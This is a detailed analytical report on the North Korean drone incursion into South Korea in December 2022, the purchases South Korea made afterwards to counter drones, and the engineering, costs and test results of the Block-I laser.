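# South Korea's Counter-Drone Purchases after the North Korean Drone Incursion of December 2022

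## What happened on 26 December 2022, and why was no drone shot down?

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones flew into South Korea. One crossed northern Seoul, entered the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office and returned to North Korea. The other four flew around Ganghwa Island, on the coast west of the capital, until South Korean radar lost them. The military sent up about twenty aircraft and fired about a hundred rounds but hit none of the drones. One of its planes crashed after take-off.

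North Korean drones had crossed the border before. In 2014 South Koreans found three wrecks near the border, and some of the drones had filmed the presidential office (Ji, 2022, *North Korean drones cross border*). More crossed in 2015 and 2016. In June 2017 another wreck was found on a mountain in Inje, in the north-east. It had flown about 490 kilometres and photographed the American missile-defence base at Seongju, according to Yang in *Multiple North Korean Drones Invade Airspace*. After the first find in 2014, the defence ministry promised to "build a strike system linked with detection equipment", Yang reports in *Military's Drone Countermeasures Again 'Turning a Blind Eye'*. That link was still missing eight years later, which explains much of what follows.

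### Who defends, who buys and who designs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) directs South Korean military operations. Under it, several headquarters share responsibility for watching the airspace. The army's 1st Corps defends the front north-west of Seoul. The Capital Defense Command, the Seoul garrison, covers the airspace over the capital, including P-73, the no-fly zone around the presidential office in the Yongsan district. The Air Force Operations Command controls the fighters and issues the drone alert, code-named "Durumi".

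A separate agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), buys weapons and manages their development. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), a state laboratory, designs many of them. ADD also traced the 2017 wreck to North Korea, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *USFK Continues to Assess North Korean Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2017). On the day of the incursion, DAPA already had an anti-drone laser in development, but no unit had one.

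To shoot down a drone, a military has to detect an object, identify it, track it, decide to fire, and fire. These steps are called the engagement chain, and if any of them fails, the drone survives. The final step can be a hard kill, which damages the drone physically with a gun, a laser or another drone, or a soft kill, which stops it electronically, mainly by jamming its control or navigation signals. Under the South Korean manual in force that day, troops were to give warning broadcasts and fire warning shots while a drone was still north of the Military Demarcation Line, the land border. Once it crossed, they were to detect, identify and shoot it down, as Jang explained in *When North Korean Drones Roamed Over Seoul... Anti-Aircraft Guns Left 'Helpless'*.

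### The day by the clock

At 10:19 a.m., an air-defence unit under 1st Corps noticed a track on its radar, and by 10:25 it had identified the track as a drone. These times come from the JCS's own readiness inspection, which Oh reported in *North Korea Drone Response Situation Communication, Power Operation, and Training 'Overall Inadequate'*. The JCS had given 10:25 as the time of detection in its first public accounts.

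The drone was painted sky blue and had a wingspan of about two metres. It flew at roughly 100 kilometres an hour and an altitude of about 3 kilometres, past Paju and Goyang and into Seoul, where it crossed the northern districts. The Seoul garrison detected it near P-73 at 10:50. Nobody there knew that 1st Corps had been watching a drone for half an hour. The garrison's staff investigated on their own and contacted the JCS at 11:27, according to *South Korean drones sent to North was 'exercise of self-defense'* (Jung, 2023).

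The JCS chairman, Kim Seung-gyeom, learned of the intrusion at 11:36. Three minutes later, a KA-1 propeller-driven light attack aircraft crashed after taking off from Wonju to join the hunt for the drones. Both pilots ejected safely. The Durumi alert went out at about noon, and President Yoon Suk Yeol learned of the intrusion at 12:12.

The Air Force Operations Command did not identify the other four drones until 12:57, when they were heading for Ganghwa and the sea to its west. According to Asia Economy's *North Korean drone stirs our airspace for 7 hours*, the military later judged that North Korea had sent them as a diversion. Aviation authorities stopped take-offs at Gimpo airport at 13:08 and at Incheon, the country's main international airport, at 13:22. Take-offs resumed at both airports at 14:10.

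By then F-15K, F-16 and F-5 fighters were airborne, along with KA-1s and four types of helicopter. Marines made six warning broadcasts and fired five warning shots. Near Jumundo, a small island west of Ganghwa, a thermal camera detected a target, and a Cobra attack helicopter fired about 100 rounds at it and missed. By 15:20 all the tracks had disappeared, according to the chronology the JCS gave parliament two days later, reported in Yang's *Military to Conduct Joint Air Defense Drill on 29th*. The Seoul drone had spent three hours in the South. Searchers found no debris from the other four on nearby beaches. The military issued its highest readiness alert at about 16:00, after the tracks had disappeared, a delay criticized in an editorial republished in Asia News Network's *North Korean drone infiltration reveals holes in South Korea's capabilities* (2022).

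### Where the chain broke

Detection partly worked, since radar operators found all five drones for at least part of their flights. The JCS admitted the next day that it struggled to detect or hit drones smaller than 3 metres; the defence minister, Lee Jong-seop, told parliament that the threshold was 6 metres, according to Kadidal (2023). According to internal ministry data that Yang revealed in *Equipped with Drone Response System?*, existing systems could neither detect nor strike anything under 3 metres. That assessment was too pessimistic about detection, but correct that the systems could not strike such drones.

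Air-defence radars were part of the difficulty. Many were built to discard small, slow, low-flying objects because those were nearly always birds, the drone specialist David Hambling told Air Force Times. Coverage was also thin. The garrison's small-drone radar had a range of 9 kilometres and tracked the Seoul drone only intermittently. The military had no small-drone radar or local air-defence radar on the north-western islands, where the other four drones flew, so it depended on an air force control radar designed for larger objects.

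1st Corps took six minutes to identify the drone, which is respectable given that thousands of aircraft, birds and civilian drones cross its screens daily. (The next day the military scrambled aircraft against what turned out to be a flock of birds.) The operators covering the no-fly zone in Seoul did worse, failing to recognise the drone because it kept appearing and disappearing on radar, leaving scattered dots instead of a line.

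The next failure, and the most embarrassing, was in passing the track on. Yang and Jang's *Military Admits 'Comprehensive Failures' in Responding to North Korean Drones* covers the findings that JCS inspectors reported to parliament on 26 January 2023. 1st Corps had a high-speed network for this purpose but used neither it nor the military's shared information system. Word went out by ordinary landline at 11:00, ten minutes after the garrison had found the drone for itself. One official said this was because the first assessment had not rated the situation an emergency, according to a Korea Herald report relayed by C-UAS Hub. Even a prompt message on the air-defence network would not have reached the Capital Defense Command, which needed it most but was not connected to that network until January.

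A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 50 kilometres in the 31 minutes between the first radar contact and the garrison's own. The order for the Durumi alert came about an hour and a half after the first suspicion of an abnormal track. The inspectors also faulted the Durumi procedure for limiting how far search and strike forces could move at the same time, which they argued was necessary against a small, fast target. Crews had not practised against realistic targets either, as exercises had used a 500MD helicopter as the enemy drone.

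South Korea's short-range guns, the Vulcan and the Biho, cannot fire on a track from someone else's radar. The Biho's crew must first acquire the target with the vehicle's own sensors, and a Vulcan crew must see it by eye. The drones stayed outside the range or the sensor coverage of both, so the guns never fired. The military had bought better radar after the early incursions but had not connected it to any weapon, a link that was also missing in 2014.

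Soft-kill systems did not stop the drones either. The military had introduced six jammers in 2016 with a range of about 2 kilometres, as Yang reported in *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*, so they could not reach a drone at an altitude of 3 kilometres, even directly overhead. A longer range might not have helped much, because the drones seem to have followed pre-planned routes without emitting radio signals, according to The War Zone's *North Korean Drone Entered No-Fly Zone Over President's Office In Seoul*. If so, there was no control link to jam, only satellite navigation.

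Aircraft were the remaining option. A KA-1 chased the Seoul drone almost to the border. The plane has to fly faster than 100 kilometres an hour to stay in the air, so its crew had to keep correcting course and finding the drone again by eye. At one point they could have fired but held back because there were homes nearby.

The JCS operations director, Kang Shin-chul, apologised for the failure to shoot down any drones and cited public safety as a reason for it. Shin Jong-woo, an analyst at the Korea Defense and Security Forum, thought the decision to hold back was sound, since debris from exploding shells falls on people below. The military columnist Choi Hyun-ho was less convinced. He told the Korea Herald, in an article carried by Daum News as *N.Korean drone infiltration leaves military's capabilities in question* (2022), that the forces seemed to have no other means of interception left,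 regardless of their stated concern for civilians.

The record mostly supports Choi. The helicopter off Jumundo fired about a hundred rounds and missed. The ground guns never had a target, so nobody had to decide whether to use them. A decision to hold fire prevented a shot in only one known case, the KA-1's, and that shot was far from certain to hit.

Shin also said the military assessed the drones too slowly to engage them before they reached inhabited areas. The late information and the refusal to fire over houses were therefore partly connected, because with every minute of delay the Seoul drone flew further over places where nobody would shoot. American intelligence analysts reached a similar diagnosis in a leaked classified assessment from March 2023, described in a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). They listed slow communication between ground radars and aircraft,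 gaps in coverage, worry about collateral damage and a lack of clear rules of engagement for commanders. They expected South Korea to need three to five years to fully carry out its fixes.

A prompt call from 1st Corps probably would not have brought a drone down with the weapons available that day. Aircraft would have been up sooner and over less populated ground, but the same pilots would have had the same guns and the same difficulty seeing a sky-blue object two metres across.

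### The no-fly zone

For ten days the military insisted that no drone had entered P-73, a circle with a radius of 3.7 kilometres. Minister Lee told parliament on 28 December that he was confident the drone had not come as far as Yongsan. The next day Kim Byung-joo, an opposition lawmaker and former four-star general, suggested that it had passed just north of the president's office. A JCS spokesman called the story baseless, and the defence ministry's spokesman said that spreading such falsehoods was "an act favorable to the enemy", according to Daum News' *The Military's Response to North Korean Drones Was "Altogether Incompetent"*.

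Kim was close to the truth. The JCS's inspectors began re-examining the radar records on 27 December, and when they connected the radar points over Seoul, the line crossed the northern end of P-73. The JCS concluded on 3 January that the drone had entered the zone and briefed Yoon the next day. According to Daum News' *Military admits North Korean drone got near president's office*, Yoon ordered the military to disclose the finding. The military publicly reversed its position on 5 January but still refused to publish the exact track.

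It is still unclear whether the drone photographed the president's office. The JCS said the drone could not have obtained better images than Google's. On the day of the reversal, the National Intelligence Service told lawmakers it could not rule out that the drone had photographed the office, according to Ji (2023) in *South Korean military admits North Korean drone entered presidential office no-fly zone*. By late January the JCS had a more specific argument, based on its belief that the drone had carried a commercial camera fixed to point straight down, according to Daum News' *South and North violated armistice with December drone flights*.

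If so, the geometry supports the JCS. From a height of 3 kilometres at the edge of a circle with a 3.7-kilometre radius, the centre is about 51 degrees off the vertical, so a lens pointing straight down would need a field of view of more than 100 degrees to capture it. But nobody recovered this drone, and the camera is a guess based on the wrecks of 2014 and 2017. The JCS had also already been wrong about where the drone flew, so the intelligence service's answer is safer.

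### The armistice and the reckoning

South Korea responded the same day by sending three drones into North Korea to photograph military sites. The United Nations Command, which supervises the 1953 Korean War armistice, investigated both sets of flights. On 26 January 2023 it found that both Koreas had violated the armistice by sending drones across the border, but that the armistice permitted South Korea's attempts to shoot down the North Korean drones (United Nations Command, 2023). South Korea maintained that its flights were self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

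Military inspectors decided on only warnings for about ten officers, Yang reported in *Drone Inspection Results... Controversy Over 'Self-Audit and Self-Discipline' Again*. The commanders of 1st Corps, the Seoul garrison and the Air Force Operations Command received written warnings, and Kim Seung-gyeom, the JCS chairman, received a verbal one. The defence ministry had acted faster on spending, unveiling a plan within two days of the incursion to spend 560 billion won on counter-drone equipment over five years.

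## What did South Korea buy afterwards, and did it buy faster?

The defence ministry's 560 billion won was to go to four projects between 2023 and 2027, according to Reuters' *South Korea to spend $440 million until 2027 to counter North Korea drones* (2022). The sum was about half a per cent of the 107.4 trillion won that the ministry meant to spend on new equipment in those years, going by the figures in Yang's *Is the Defense Mid-Term Plan Prepared for 'Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Readiness'?*

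The four projects were a portable system against small drones, the Block-I laser, an integrated system combining detection with jamming, and a longer-term jammer programme called the small-drone countermeasure. Much of this work was already under way, as ADD had been developing the laser since 2019 and the electronics and missile maker LIG Nex1 had taken on the jammer in August 2022. The ministry publishes a five-year plan every year and is very unlikely to have drafted this one in two days. The incursion probably affected how much attention the plan received more than what it contained.

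Yang was sceptical at the time, pointing out in *The Ministry of National Defense's Drone Measures with Low Success Rate* that the ministry had promised a laser and new anti-aircraft guns in 2017, after the Inje wreck. DAPA had publicised a radar-linked jamming system as world-class in June 2022, yet no unit had it. The ministry wanted to buy the portable system through a rapid-acquisition scheme, but only 14 of its 30 projects had reached the military within six months.

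The main programmes went as follows.

| Programme | Purpose | Maker | Price (won) | Promised | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-I laser | Destroy small drones at close range | Hanwha Aerospace, with ADD | 87.1 billion to develop, about 97 billion to produce | 2027 (ministry); production in 2024 (Hanwha) | Deliveries from late 2024 |
| Critical-area system | Detect and jam drones at key sites | Hanwha Systems | About 30 billion for 22 sets | 2027, the ministry's date for an integrated system | Contract in December 2023; work continuing in March 2025 |
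| Vehicle-mounted sets | Jam, capture and intercept drones | Hanwha Systems | 5 billion for 33 sets | December 2024 | Contract in December 2023 |
| Portable jammer | Fill the gap in units' defences | Open tender | – | 2024 | Bidding open in January 2023 |
| Small-drone countermeasure | Jam small drones | LIG Nex1 | – | After 2027 | In development in March 2025 |
| Frontline system | Detect and stop drones at the border | – | 121.7 billion | 2027 | Procurement plan in preparation in April 2025 |

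### The laser

The laser seems to be the strongest evidence that South Korea bought faster. Two days after the incursion, the ministry expected development to finish in 2026 and units to receive the weapon from 2027. The laser passed its combat-suitability assessment in April 2023, and DAPA signed the production contract with Hanwha Aerospace on 25 June 2024, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea's DAPA Signs Contract for Laser Anti-Aircraft Weapon Mass Production* (2024). Deliveries began late that year, more than two years earlier than the ministry had expected.

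However, that date is a poor baseline. Press reports had given 2023 as the completion date since 2020. In January 2023 a Hanwha spokesman told Defense News, in the article carried by Air Force Times, that the company would finish development that year and start production in 2024, and it did both. The ministry's forecast of three more years of development is hard to reconcile with its own statement that the weapon was already in test and evaluation.

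Development ran for 44 months, from August 2019 to April 2023, and the incursion came in the last four. By then the design was complete enough to test, so there was little development left to speed up. The incursion could still have sped up the next steps, which were approving production, finding the money and signing a contract. These took 14 months. Political pressure may have shortened that time, but there is no obvious way to tell by how much, and 14 months is not especially fast for a finished weapon produced by the maker of its prototype.

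The laser arrived quickly by South Korean standards, with first deliveries a little over five years after development began. *Government to Grow K-Drones* (Son Ji-hye, 2026) reports that the average weapon takes about 14 years to acquire, though the real gap is smaller if that average includes the years spent agreeing on a requirement. But DAPA and ADD had set the laser's pace well before the December 2022 incursion.

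DAPA valued the production contract at $70 million and said deliveries would be complete by 2026, as Grevatt reported in *Hanwha starts producing 'Block-I' laser weapon* (2024). That was about 97 billion won at the exchange rate of the time. DAPA would not disclose how many weapons it was buying, so outsiders cannot calculate the unit price.

### Jammers at a discount

The critical-area system is a stronger candidate for a faster purchase. Hanwha Systems announced the contract on 22 December 2023, four days short of a year after the incursion. According to KED Global's *Hanwha wins S.Korean military anti-drone system deals* (2023), the 22 sets were for places such as central Seoul and air force airfields. Each set has a detection radar, optical and thermal cameras, a jammer and a control console. South Korea had never fielded such a system. At about 1.4 billion won a set, it was cheap by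 military standards.

The price was low partly because Hanwha chose to bid low. DAPA had budgeted 48.6 billion won, and Hanwha bid 29 billion, according to BizHanKook's *Hanwha Systems vs. LIG Nex1*. The widely mentioned price cut of "more than 40%" was therefore a discount on DAPA's budget, not on an earlier Hanwha offer. LIG Nex1 also bid below the budget, offering 37.3 billion won, or 23% less. Hanwha described the lost profit as an investment in future contracts.

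The low price saved taxpayers nearly 20 billion won. The industry complained that DAPA chose mainly on price, which gave companies little reason to offer more than the minimum. An industry official also told BizHanKook that subcontractors could have to absorb the losses. Neither complaint is evidence that the 22 sets work badly. The more practical danger is that a company that bids low to win later orders may not get them. The obvious next order was for the frontline system.

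It is unclear which drones the jammers can stop, since those of 2022 may have had no control link to jam. Bruce Bennett, a defence researcher at the think tank RAND, told Defense News that South Korea also had to attack the drones' satellite navigation, with enough power to make it fail. He expected this to be difficult because North Korea has itself been jamming satellite navigation for about twenty years and has probably learned to protect its own drones.

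LIG Nex1 was still developing its jammer in March 2025. By April, the project for the jammer's successor was running late, according to BizHanKook's *Two Conditions for Securing Competitiveness in Next-Generation Export Item 'Anti-Drone'*.

### The frontline system loses its budget

DAPA planned the frontline system for the general outposts, the guard positions just south of the Demilitarized Zone. It would combine jammers with weapons to shoot down both drones and the rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been sending over the border. DAPA requested 10 billion won for 2025, but on 10 December 2024 the National Assembly cut this to 46 million won, about a third of the price of one vehicle-mounted jamming set.

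The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly, which passed the budget by 183 votes to 94 a week after President Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law. A South Korean president cannot veto a budget. BizHanKook's *'Frontline Anti-Drone Integrated System' Budget Slashed* covers the cuts in detail but gives no reason for this one.

The Assembly cut only 570 million won from the 71.2 billion set aside for the laser, less than 1%, so the majority was evidently not trying to stop counter-drone weapons in general. Unlike the laser, the frontline system had no contractor. Its feasibility study may not have been finished either, since BizHanKook reported its completion only in March 2025. Lawmakers may have concluded that DAPA could not spend the money in 2025. This is a guess, but later events fit it reasonably well.

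BizHanKook wrote in December that the cut had effectively cancelled the project. Three months later it reported that DAPA would choose a contractor in 2025 after all, and that normal funding would resume in 2026. The total budget was 121.7 billion won and the fielding date was still 2027. In April 2025 DAPA was drawing up the project's strategy and procurement plan.

It is unclear whether DAPA has since signed a contract. On 26 June 2026 the defence ministry announced that it would deploy systems against small drones along the border and at forward bases, with commercial equipment entering service from 2027 (Majumdar, *South Korea plans rapid expansion of UAV, C-UAS capabilities*). The use of commercial equipment suggests that the frontline system, which would cover the same area, was not close to arriving.

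An administrative rule may explain part of the difference between the two systems. Defence projects costing 50 billion won or more have to pass a feasibility study, which usually takes about eight months. The critical-area system was budgeted at 48.6 billion won, just under that threshold, while the frontline system was far above it.

### Buying by mission

In 2026 the government turned its attention from individual purchases to how it buys equipment. On 4 June it adopted a national strategy for drones and counter-drone equipment, with ten tasks and a new office under the prime minister to supervise them. *A Two-Trillion-Won Public Drone Market over Five Years* (Jung Jong-o, 2026) reports that the government expects public bodies to spend about 2 trillion won on this equipment over five years.

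The strategy is industrial policy at least as much as defence policy. South Korea has about 600 drone manufacturers. Most have annual sales of 170 million won or less, and many do little more than assemble Chinese parts. Public bodies order small numbers of many different models, so no company can count on enough sales to build a production line. The strategy also includes national performance standards for counter-drone equipment and a legal basis for a joint counter-drone command.

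DAPA was given one of the ten tasks, which is to pool all ministries' drone and counter-drone purchases from 2027. *DAPA to Pool Public Purchases of Drones and Counter-Drone Equipment* (Choi Ran, 2026) describes the planned process. Ministries will send their requirements to the prime minister's policy coordination office, and DAPA will review them and pick out those it can combine. A new committee under the same office will make the final decision. DAPA will not pool purchases of high-security equipment or of specialised machines such as attack drones.

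Pooling depends on how the ministries write their requirements. Suppose the police want a drone that flies for exactly 30 minutes and the forest service wants one that flies for 35. With fixed specifications like these, DAPA may have to buy two models. Cho Jun-hyun, who leads DAPA's pooling team, said that such requirements make it almost impossible to combine orders. He offered two alternatives:

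- A range: the drone must fly for 20 to 40 minutes. One model could then satisfy both the police and the forest service.
- A mission: the drone must be able to patrol an area of 5 square kilometres for an hour. The buyer leaves speed, altitude and camera to the manufacturer, who might offer a fast drone with an ordinary camera or a slower one that sees further.

Both examples concern drones, but the idea may be more useful for buying equipment that stops them. A jammer can meet its specified range and still fail to reach the drone, as those of 2016 did. A buyer who instead asks for protection against a two-metre drone at an altitude of 3 kilometres might discover the problem before signing the contract.

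DAPA intends to speed up purchases by replacing its own test and evaluation with an acceptance inspection by the body that ordered the equipment. This seems sensible for a patrol drone, which the police can test by flying it for an hour, but jammers are harder to test. At a meeting in April 2025, companies told DAPA's head, Seok Jong-gun, that South Korea had no site for testing medium- and long-range jammers, BizHanKook reported. Such tests need a lot of empty airspace, and the law on radio waves severely restricts them. Without a suitable site, a ministry could accept a jammer without ever testing it at full power. DAPA said it was considering military firing ranges or new sites on the west coast.

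Other changes are meant to shorten the wait before a purchase begins. The defence ministry's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Rule of the Defense Acquisition Program Act* (2026) describes a reform that, since 1 July 2026, has required the military to set a requirement, study the options and verify the need in one combined process instead of one after another. Oh Dong-ryong (2026) reports in *Military to Create a Defence Drone Headquarters* that the ministry is also seeking a separate rapid-acquisition law for drones. Son reported that the government wants to raise the threshold for feasibility studies from 50 billion to 100 billion won and offer a fast track of about six months. A project the size of the frontline system would still need a study unless it was exempted, and the fast track would save it two months at most.

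Some purchases will remain slow whatever the rules. In August 2026 a government procurement committee approved 3.4 trillion won for counter-drone protection for the army's K2 tanks, including jammers and remote-controlled guns. That is six times the amount in the 2022 plan, but the work will run from 2028 to 2046, according to a Korea JoongAng Daily report relayed by Unmanned Airspace.

### The 2027 budget

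The government has proposed a defence budget of 73.3 trillion won for 2027, up 8.2%, the largest percentage rise since 2008 (Choi, *2027 Budget Proposal*, 2026). The ministry and DAPA set aside just over 806 billion won of this for drones and counter-drone equipment, according to Park Su-chan's *800 Billion Won for Drones and Counter-Drones* (2026).

The total does not reveal how much will go towards stopping drones and how much towards flying them. A breakdown in Son's article helps, although it uses a different count, under which drone and counter-drone spending rises from 369.1 billion won in 2026 to 601.5 billion in 2027. The counter-drone part more than doubles:

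| Counter-drone spending (billion won) | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Jamming and interception | 43.0 | 91.6 |
| Training and operational support | 0.3 | 39.3 |
| Total | 93.6 | 206.5 |

The December 2022 plan averaged 112 billion won a year. If the categories are comparable, which is uncertain, spending in 2026 was still below that average, and the large increase comes only in the plan's final year. The growth in training money is also notable because crews in 2022 had practised against a helicopter.

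Park warned that the military was buying a growing range of equipment with similar functions and risked paying twice for the same capability. The purchases since 2022 partly support this. The critical-area sets, the vehicle-mounted sets, the portable system, LIG Nex1's programme and the frontline system all include jammers, and so will the K2 tanks. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a tank cannot use a jammer installed at an airfield and a second layer is useful when the first one fails. Developing each jammer separately is harder to justify. In *South Korea's Drone Security*, Yang Uk (2026) made the broader complaint that South Korea still thinks mainly about acquiring platforms and too little about connecting detection to strike.

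DAPA's pooling plan only partly addresses Park's criticism of duplication within the military. Its stated aim is to buy fewer types in larger numbers, but it is designed to combine orders from different ministries, such as those for the police and the forest service, so it will not settle whether the army needs another jammer.

On 16 November 2026 the Assembly's defence committee voted to add a net 1.42 trillion won to the defence budget, including about 800 billion for the weapons spending that DAPA manages. But it cut money for border outposts and attack drones, according to Park's *KF-21 and Apache Budgets Rise* (2026). The outpost money may not have been for the frontline counter-drone system, since the proposal also contained 50 billion won to upgrade the outposts' surveillance equipment. The full Assembly still had to approve the committee's version.

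## How does the Block-I laser work, and how well has it performed?

Block-I, also known as Cheongwang ("light of the sky"), brings down a drone by heating a small spot on it until an essential part fails. In every public account of its trials and demonstrations, it hit every target it fired at. But most of these results come from only a few targets, and the laser's range is only about 3 kilometres, roughly the altitude of the drone that flew over Seoul in 2022.

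### One engagement

A radar first detects the drone and provides its direction. The laser's turret turns that way, and a camera picks up the drone. The radar track is far too coarse for aiming the beam, which must be pointed to within about 0.0004 of a degree to stay on a 2-centimetre patch from 3 kilometres away.

The weapon then tracks the drone by camera and aims at a weak point. After approval to fire, the beam heats that point to more than 700°C and burns the engine or the electronics, according to Daum's *Korea's 'Star Wars' era begins as laser drone killer enters mass production* (2024). That temperature is above aluminium's melting point of 660°C. The drone crashes, and the crew moves on to the next one.

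The difficult part is keeping the beam on the same few square centimetres of a moving drone. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, and if the beam slips during that time, the heated patch starts to cool.

The laser's usefulness depends on radar. Lee Illwoo of the Korea Defense Network doubted that South Korean radars could detect North Korean drones well enough for the laser to be much use (Kim, 2024, *South Korea to deploy laser weapons to intercept North Korean drones*). His doubt is reasonable, since the garrison's radar tracked the Seoul drone only intermittently in 2022.

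### The beam and the dwell time

Block-I is a fibre laser, so its light builds up inside a long, thin strand of glass. Small semiconductor lasers feed energy to atoms of a metal, usually ytterbium, mixed into the glass. When light of the right wavelength passes an energised atom, the atom gives off more light of the same wavelength, in the same direction and in step with it. Reflectors send the light back and forth, and it grows stronger with each pass. The component that produces this light is called the oscillator.

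Too much power in a single fibre distorts the light or damages the glass. ADD therefore merges several lasers of slightly different wavelengths into one beam, as Giovanzanti, Cazalet and colleagues reported in *South Korea's ADD develops laser-power enhancing technology*. According to Aju Daily, the method uses refraction. A prism spreads white light into a rainbow by bending each colour by a different amount, and ADD's optics in effect do the reverse.

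The dwell time, which is how long the beam must stay on one spot, is roughly:

dwell time = (energy needed per square centimetre × area of the spot) ÷ (laser power × share of the light that gets through the air)

The 20-kilowatt laser delivers 200 kilojoules in ten seconds, about enough to bring half a litre of water to the boil. This small amount of heat destroys a drone only because it is concentrated on a small area. *K-Defense's New Weapon* (Wu, 2026) describes the spot as the size of a coin. If the spot is 2 centimetres across, the beam is more than 60,000 times as intense as direct sunlight.

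A laser takes longer to damage a more distant target. The smallest spot that a given set of optics can produce grows in width in proportion to range, so at three times the distance its area is nine times larger and the beam must stay on the target at least nine times as long. Air also weakens the beam. If each kilometre of air lets through 80% of the light, about half of it reaches a target 3 kilometres away. If haze cuts this to 50% per kilometre, only an eighth arrives.

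### Figures that seem to conflict

Reports from 2024 give a dwell time of 10 to 20 seconds, while some from 2026 give 1 to 2 seconds. Most of this difference comes from describing different targets. On 1 June 2026 DAPA announced that a Korean-made oscillator would replace the imported one, and it gave separate times for two kinds of drone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Succeeds in Localizing Laser Anti-Aircraft Weapon Generator*:

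| Target | Imported oscillator | Korean-made oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary-wing drone | 2–4 seconds | 1–2 seconds |
| Fixed-wing drone | More than 10 seconds | A few seconds |

The 2024 figure therefore fits fixed-wing drones and the old oscillator, while the 2026 figure is for rotary-wing drones and the new one. The North Korean drones that South Korea has recovered had fixed wings, so "a few seconds" is the relevant figure. It applies only to lasers not yet built, because DAPA will install the new oscillator in future production batches. Units that already have the laser presumably still need more than ten seconds.

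ADD had ordered the oscillator in 2021 under a 24.3 billion won contract (Giovanzanti, Dominguez and Kim, *Hanwha to develop laser oscillator for air-defence system*). DAPA says the oscillator improves output and other key measures by more than 50%. A 50% increase in power would by itself shorten the dwell time by only a third. The larger reductions suggest that the beam is also tighter, or that the old laser heated fixed-wing drones so slowly that much of the heat escaped.

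The new oscillator may also explain why Wu reports an output of 27 kilowatts at a demonstration on 16 September 2026, when the usual figure is 20. If the oscillator raised the output by 50% to 27 kilowatts, the old output was about 18, which a manufacturer could fairly call "20-kilowatt class". The demonstration laser would then have been one of the first with the new oscillator. This is a guess, and Wu also gives the weapon's current output as about 20 kilowatts.

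Published ranges for the Block-I vary from 2 to 3 kilometres. Both figures can be right, because range depends on the target and atmospheric conditions. Three kilometres is probably the limit in good conditions.

Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero, World's First Operational Deployment of Laser Weapon* considered this range sufficient because North Korean drones fly at about the same height. But range is the straight-line distance from the laser, so a drone at an altitude of 3 kilometres would be in range only for an instant, directly overhead. A drone at 2 kilometres, moving at the speed of the Seoul drone, could be in range for up to 160 seconds. That is ample time even for the old oscillator, so Block-I would have been a good weapon against such a drone in 2022. It would have been nearly useless against the drone that actually came, because that one flew higher.

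### The 2,000-won shot

DAPA and Hanwha both say a shot costs about 2,000 won, or $1.50. The electricity for the beam costs far less. Fibre lasers typically turn about a third of their electricity into light, so a ten-second shot uses roughly 0.17 kilowatt-hours, which costs 30 or 40 won from the grid. The rest of the 2,000 won may cover cooling, generator fuel or wear.

The laser's cost per shot does not include the price of the weapon itself. A Shingung, a South Korean short-range anti-aircraft missile, costs about 200 million won, according to Yang's *Korean-style Star Wars Laser Weapon Developed to Capture North Korean Drones*. The 97-billion-won production contract would have bought about 485 of them, so the lasers would have to replace that many missiles to recover the contract price, even before counting development, crews and maintenance.

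Incursions like the one in 2022, which involved five drones, will never reach that point. A war might, but by then it would matter more that a laser does not run out of ammunition while it has power.

### Limits

Water in the air is the laser's main problem. Rain and fog scatter the light, and humid air absorbs some of it, which warms the air and bends the beam. In the example above, haze cut the light reaching the target to a quarter of its clear-air value, so a 20-kilowatt laser would need about 80 kilowatts to make up the loss. DAPA hopes that the more powerful Block-II will cope better with bad weather, but early plans gave it 30 kilowatts.

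Cloud can block the beam completely. It also blocks the view of a drone's camera, so a surveillance flight above cloud would achieve little, but an attack drone can fly to programmed coordinates without a view of the ground.

The laser needs a clear line of sight, which hills and tall buildings often block in Seoul. It can also engage only one drone at a time, so a swarm would take longer to stop, as Army Recognition noted in *South Korea deploys Skylight laser weapon to protect Seoul capital* (2024).

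Block-I also cannot follow the threat. It is about the size of a shipping container, as Seo and Lendon observed in *South Korea to mass produce lasers that can take out drones*. A truck or aircraft can carry it, and it seems to have its own generator, but Armada International concluded in *Republic of Korea to Field Counter-drone Laser* (2024) that it was meant to fire from a fixed position. An enemy who learns that position can plan a route around it.

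In a city, the laser has a great advantage over a gun because no shells fall on the people below. The drone still falls, however, and any light that misses it keeps going. A beam that leaves a mirror 30 centimetres wide and comes to a focus at 3 kilometres would be about 3 metres wide 30 kilometres beyond the focus. If the air absorbed none of it, the light there would still be nearly three times as intense as direct sunlight. Light from a fibre laser of this kind is infrared, so a pilot would not see it or know to look away.

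Gimpo airport is less than 20 kilometres from central Seoul, so crews have to know which aircraft are behind a high target and which buildings are behind a low one.

### Where the lasers are

The first Block-I was to go to the defence ministry's compound in Yongsan, according to Wu. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Hanwha plans to build armored vehicle carrying a counter-drone laser* that the weapon is at several important sites, including one near the Blue House, which is again the president's office. Army Recognition reported in December 2024 that frontline units would also receive it.

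The number of Block-I lasers in service is not public. DAPA promised "at least one" by the end of 2024 and more in later years. The two named sites in Seoul suggest at least two lasers, unless the military moved a single laser from one site to the other when the president moved. One laser could not have covered all of P-73, whose radius was greater than the laser's range.

### The tests

Four sets of results are public. The table's last column gives the lowest true success rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

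| Test | Hits | Reported by | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, Anheung test site | 30 of 30 | Government officials | 90% |
| September 2026, Pocheon | 6 of 6 | Hanwha | 61% |
| 1 October 2026, Gyeryongdae | 2 of 2 | Military | 22% |
| 14 October 2026, Yangpyeong | 3 of 3, by two lasers | Hanwha | 37% for the pair |

If every shot has the same chance *p* of hitting and the shots are independent, the chance of *n* hits in a row is *pⁿ*. A laser that hits 37% of the time would therefore hit three out of three in about one demonstration in 20. Real shots on one day share the same weather, crew and type of target, so they are not fully independent, and three hits are weaker evidence of the laser's reliability than this calculation implies.

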